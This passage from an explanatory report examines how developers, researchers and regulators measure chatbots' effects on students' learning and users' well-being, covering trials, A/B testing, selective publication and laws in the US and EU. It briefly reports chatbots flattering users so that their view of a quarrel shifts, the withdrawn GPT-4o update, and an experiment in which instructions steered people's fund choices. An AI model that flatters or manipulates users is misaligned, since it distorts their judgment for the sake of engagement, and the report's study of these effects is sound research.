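AI Leap also commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The centre identified 12 risks, including students withdrawing from contact with other people, and recommended judging the app by whether it helps students learn deeply and supports their wider development. The centre worked on the analysis from 22 January to 30 June 2026, and students got the app in late January, so the analysis could influence later versions of the app but hardly its launch.

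### A research network and a playbook

OpenAI has also set up the Learning Lab, a network of researchers, teachers and developers. Its founding members include Arizona State University, the UCL Knowledge Lab and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls the evidence so far "early and mixed" and says the network should support collaborations that last from one model to the next. Members share findings before the wider field sees them and get access to OpenAI's technical teams.

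OpenAI wants both long causal studies and "rapid proof points" from the network. Quick studies can catch obvious problems, but they have the short time span that OpenAI criticised when it announced its measurement suite.

Google has done more to help others run trials. It released a playbook on the approach it developed with Fab AI, which evaluated Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, and a guide to training teachers that includes the protocols from that trial. Another research group could use these documents to repeat the trial without Google, which would be better evidence than another trial by the same team.

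Google plans more trials in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Sierra Leone. Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman posted the plan for the Indian trial, *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on science achievement*, in a public registry, so anyone can notice if the results never appear. They will randomly assign classrooms within each school campus and grade, and judge Guided Learning by pupils' achievement in physics and chemistry.

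### Less to show on well-being

Developers have done some comparable work on well-being. OpenAI took part in the MIT trial on loneliness and helped pay participants in the deactivation experiment, and Google DeepMind tested personalised advice. But these studies were separate, measured different outcomes and had no common plan for following users over time.

OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) lists parental controls, age prediction, guidance from physicians and a Wellbeing Council, as well as a €500,000 grant programme for local organisations working on youth and well-being. These measures may protect teenagers, but to find out whether they do, a company would have to follow teenagers both with and without them.

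In 2025 OpenAI wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT can be a sign that the product worked. The company could show that it follows this principle by publishing a case in which it rejected an update because users fared worse, even though they used ChatGPT more. Its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update doesn't qualify, because OpenAI didn't base that decision on how users fared.

### What outside researchers can study

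OpenAI gives some researchers free credits for its API, the service through which programmers use its models. Researchers can use the API to build their own chatbot and randomly assign people to it, as the Vancouver team did with Sam. They can also pay people to use ChatGPT or give it up, and ask them to share their conversation records.

Outsiders can't randomly assign ordinary users to different versions of ChatGPT, and they see the results of a company's A/B tests only if the company publishes them or employees talk. The public learned about the tests of the GPT-4o update from both the company and its employees, after the update had gone wrong. Usage logs are private for good reason, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. But a company could publish the average difference between the two groups in an A/B test without revealing anyone's conversations.

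OpenAI could let outsiders examine its A/B tests to check whether it measured users' outcomes and whether it withheld any bad results. It already has a model for this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication.

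### When a company tests its own product

The best argument for trials run by developers is that only developers have enough users to detect a rise in rare crises. They can also see which features people used.

A company that runs a trial chooses what to measure. In May 2026, OpenAI listed "concrete signals of positive impact" from countries using its products in education. They included two figures that don't measure student learning: educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in one month, and more than nine in ten university educators surveyed in Slovakia reported being more productive.

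Six months later, OpenAI set a much better standard in a report for governments, which it announced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, the report states that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. Most of the signals from May do not meet this standard.

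How much time teachers save is also uncertain. Educators in the Slovak survey reported saving around five hours a week, while teachers in an Estonian survey estimated 1.8 hours. Both figures are respondents' own estimates, and developers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

A company can also publish only its successful trials. If it runs 20 trials of features that do nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck. Preregistration prevents selective publication only if the company registers every trial and reports every result.

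Some funders of education research now promise to publish findings regardless of the outcome. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), the US organisation Accelerate describes independent evaluations of classroom AI tools that it commissioned during the 2025–26 school year. Accelerate has promised to publish a synopsis of each one, whether the findings are "encouraging, disappointing, or inconclusive".

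An outside evaluator helps, but it may still depend on the company for future work, which would give it a reason to avoid reporting unfavourable results. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helped pay for the Sierra Leone trial, and Google and Fab AI wrote *Teaching with Gemini* together. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* lists Fab AI among the first organisations funded to study how AI affects learning under a $30 million Google.org programme.

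Organizations that help developers measure outcomes often also review the wider evidence. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, OpenAI's partner on the measurement suite, produced an influential review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). The review reports that the number of studies able to show cause and effect grew from 20 in March to 52 in November, but warns against applying the findings broadly to American schools. Given that caution, the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the review. Still, it would be sensible for someone with no stake in the suite to judge whether it works.

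### What regulators ask for

Most rules for chatbots require warnings and safety procedures, and few require evidence about how users fare. The main exception comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates products sold to diagnose or treat illness. A company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression generally has to show the FDA that the chatbot is safe and effective. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a depression app without generative AI, after a trial that compared it with a sham app.

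In November 2025, when the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI devices for mental health, it asked its advisers what evidence to require before and after such devices go on sale. Developers have to prove a benefit only if they claim one. The makers of Therabot need good trials to sell it as a treatment, while OpenAI can offer ChatGPT as a general assistant without a trial, even though many people use it for emotional support.

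In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for negative effects, especially on children, and how they make money from engagement. The orders can reveal existing evidence about outcomes, but they don't require companies to run new trials. The public may also wait years for the findings. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

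New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires a disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, California requires it to remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to suggest a break.

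Neither law requires evidence that these measures work, and some of the trials give reasons to doubt that they do. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not stop flattery from swaying their view of a quarrel. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder. A company could test reminders at different intervals and ask users some weeks later how they were sleeping and who they had spent time with.

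From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because the chatbot has become better at detecting it, and nobody could tell which without a comparison group.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A randomized trial could provide strong evidence of such an effect. In the German fund experiment, for instance, changing only the chatbot's instructions changed which fund people chose, although a loss of three pence is very unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban doesn't require companies to run such trials.

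Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could give outside researchers access to some private experiments. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines designated by the European Commission, to study risks that include harm to mental well-being. The Commission's rules list A/B test results as an example of such data. But the law covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a designated service. Researchers also can't request data that the company never collected, such as how lonely its users were after six months.

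### Requiring trials before release

Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford medical trial, recommend that developers test chatbots with human users before offering them to the public for healthcare. Their results support this, because tests with exam questions and simulated patients had not shown how little the models would help real people.

Such a test need not be expensive for a company about to offer medical advice to millions of people. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £3,000, and doctors, researchers and recruitment cost extra.

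A general rule requiring trials of all chatbots would be much harder to justify. Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* that traditional randomized trials are too slow for tools that change quickly. Developers had replaced all three models in the Oxford trial by the time the results came out. Delay can also hurt users. If a new version is better at recognising a brain haemorrhage, a six-month trial before release leaves users with worse advice during that time. A large company can pay for a trial of every update, but a small competitor may not be able to.

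School districts are making decisions about generative AI before better evidence is available. Accelerate notes that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict it in classrooms, while Miami-Dade in Florida has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. If these districts had first introduced or withdrawn the tools in randomly chosen schools, they could have compared those schools with the others to estimate the tools' effects.

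Alicea and McCormick propose building evidence in stages, examining how a tool works before testing whether it is effective. This would save money on tools that pupils barely use, like the literacy tutor that children used for a few minutes a week. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes a permanent network of volunteer school districts that would run quick randomized trials of new tools every term. Because the schools would already be recruited and the tests chosen, a trial could start within weeks of a tool's release. A one-term trial could have detected the loss the Turkish pupils suffered with plain chat, but it would miss harms that take years to appear.

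Regulators could also set stricter trial requirements for riskier changes. They might require a developer to test a new medical feature on a thousand people before launch, but let it release an ordinary update if it withheld the update from a random group and reported outcomes for both groups. Regulators could avoid requiring a new trial for every model by accepting earlier results as long as the tested feature, such as a tutor's rule against giving answers, stayed the same. Developers would still need some evidence that the feature works in the new model, because a more capable tutor may follow the same rule and teach quite differently.
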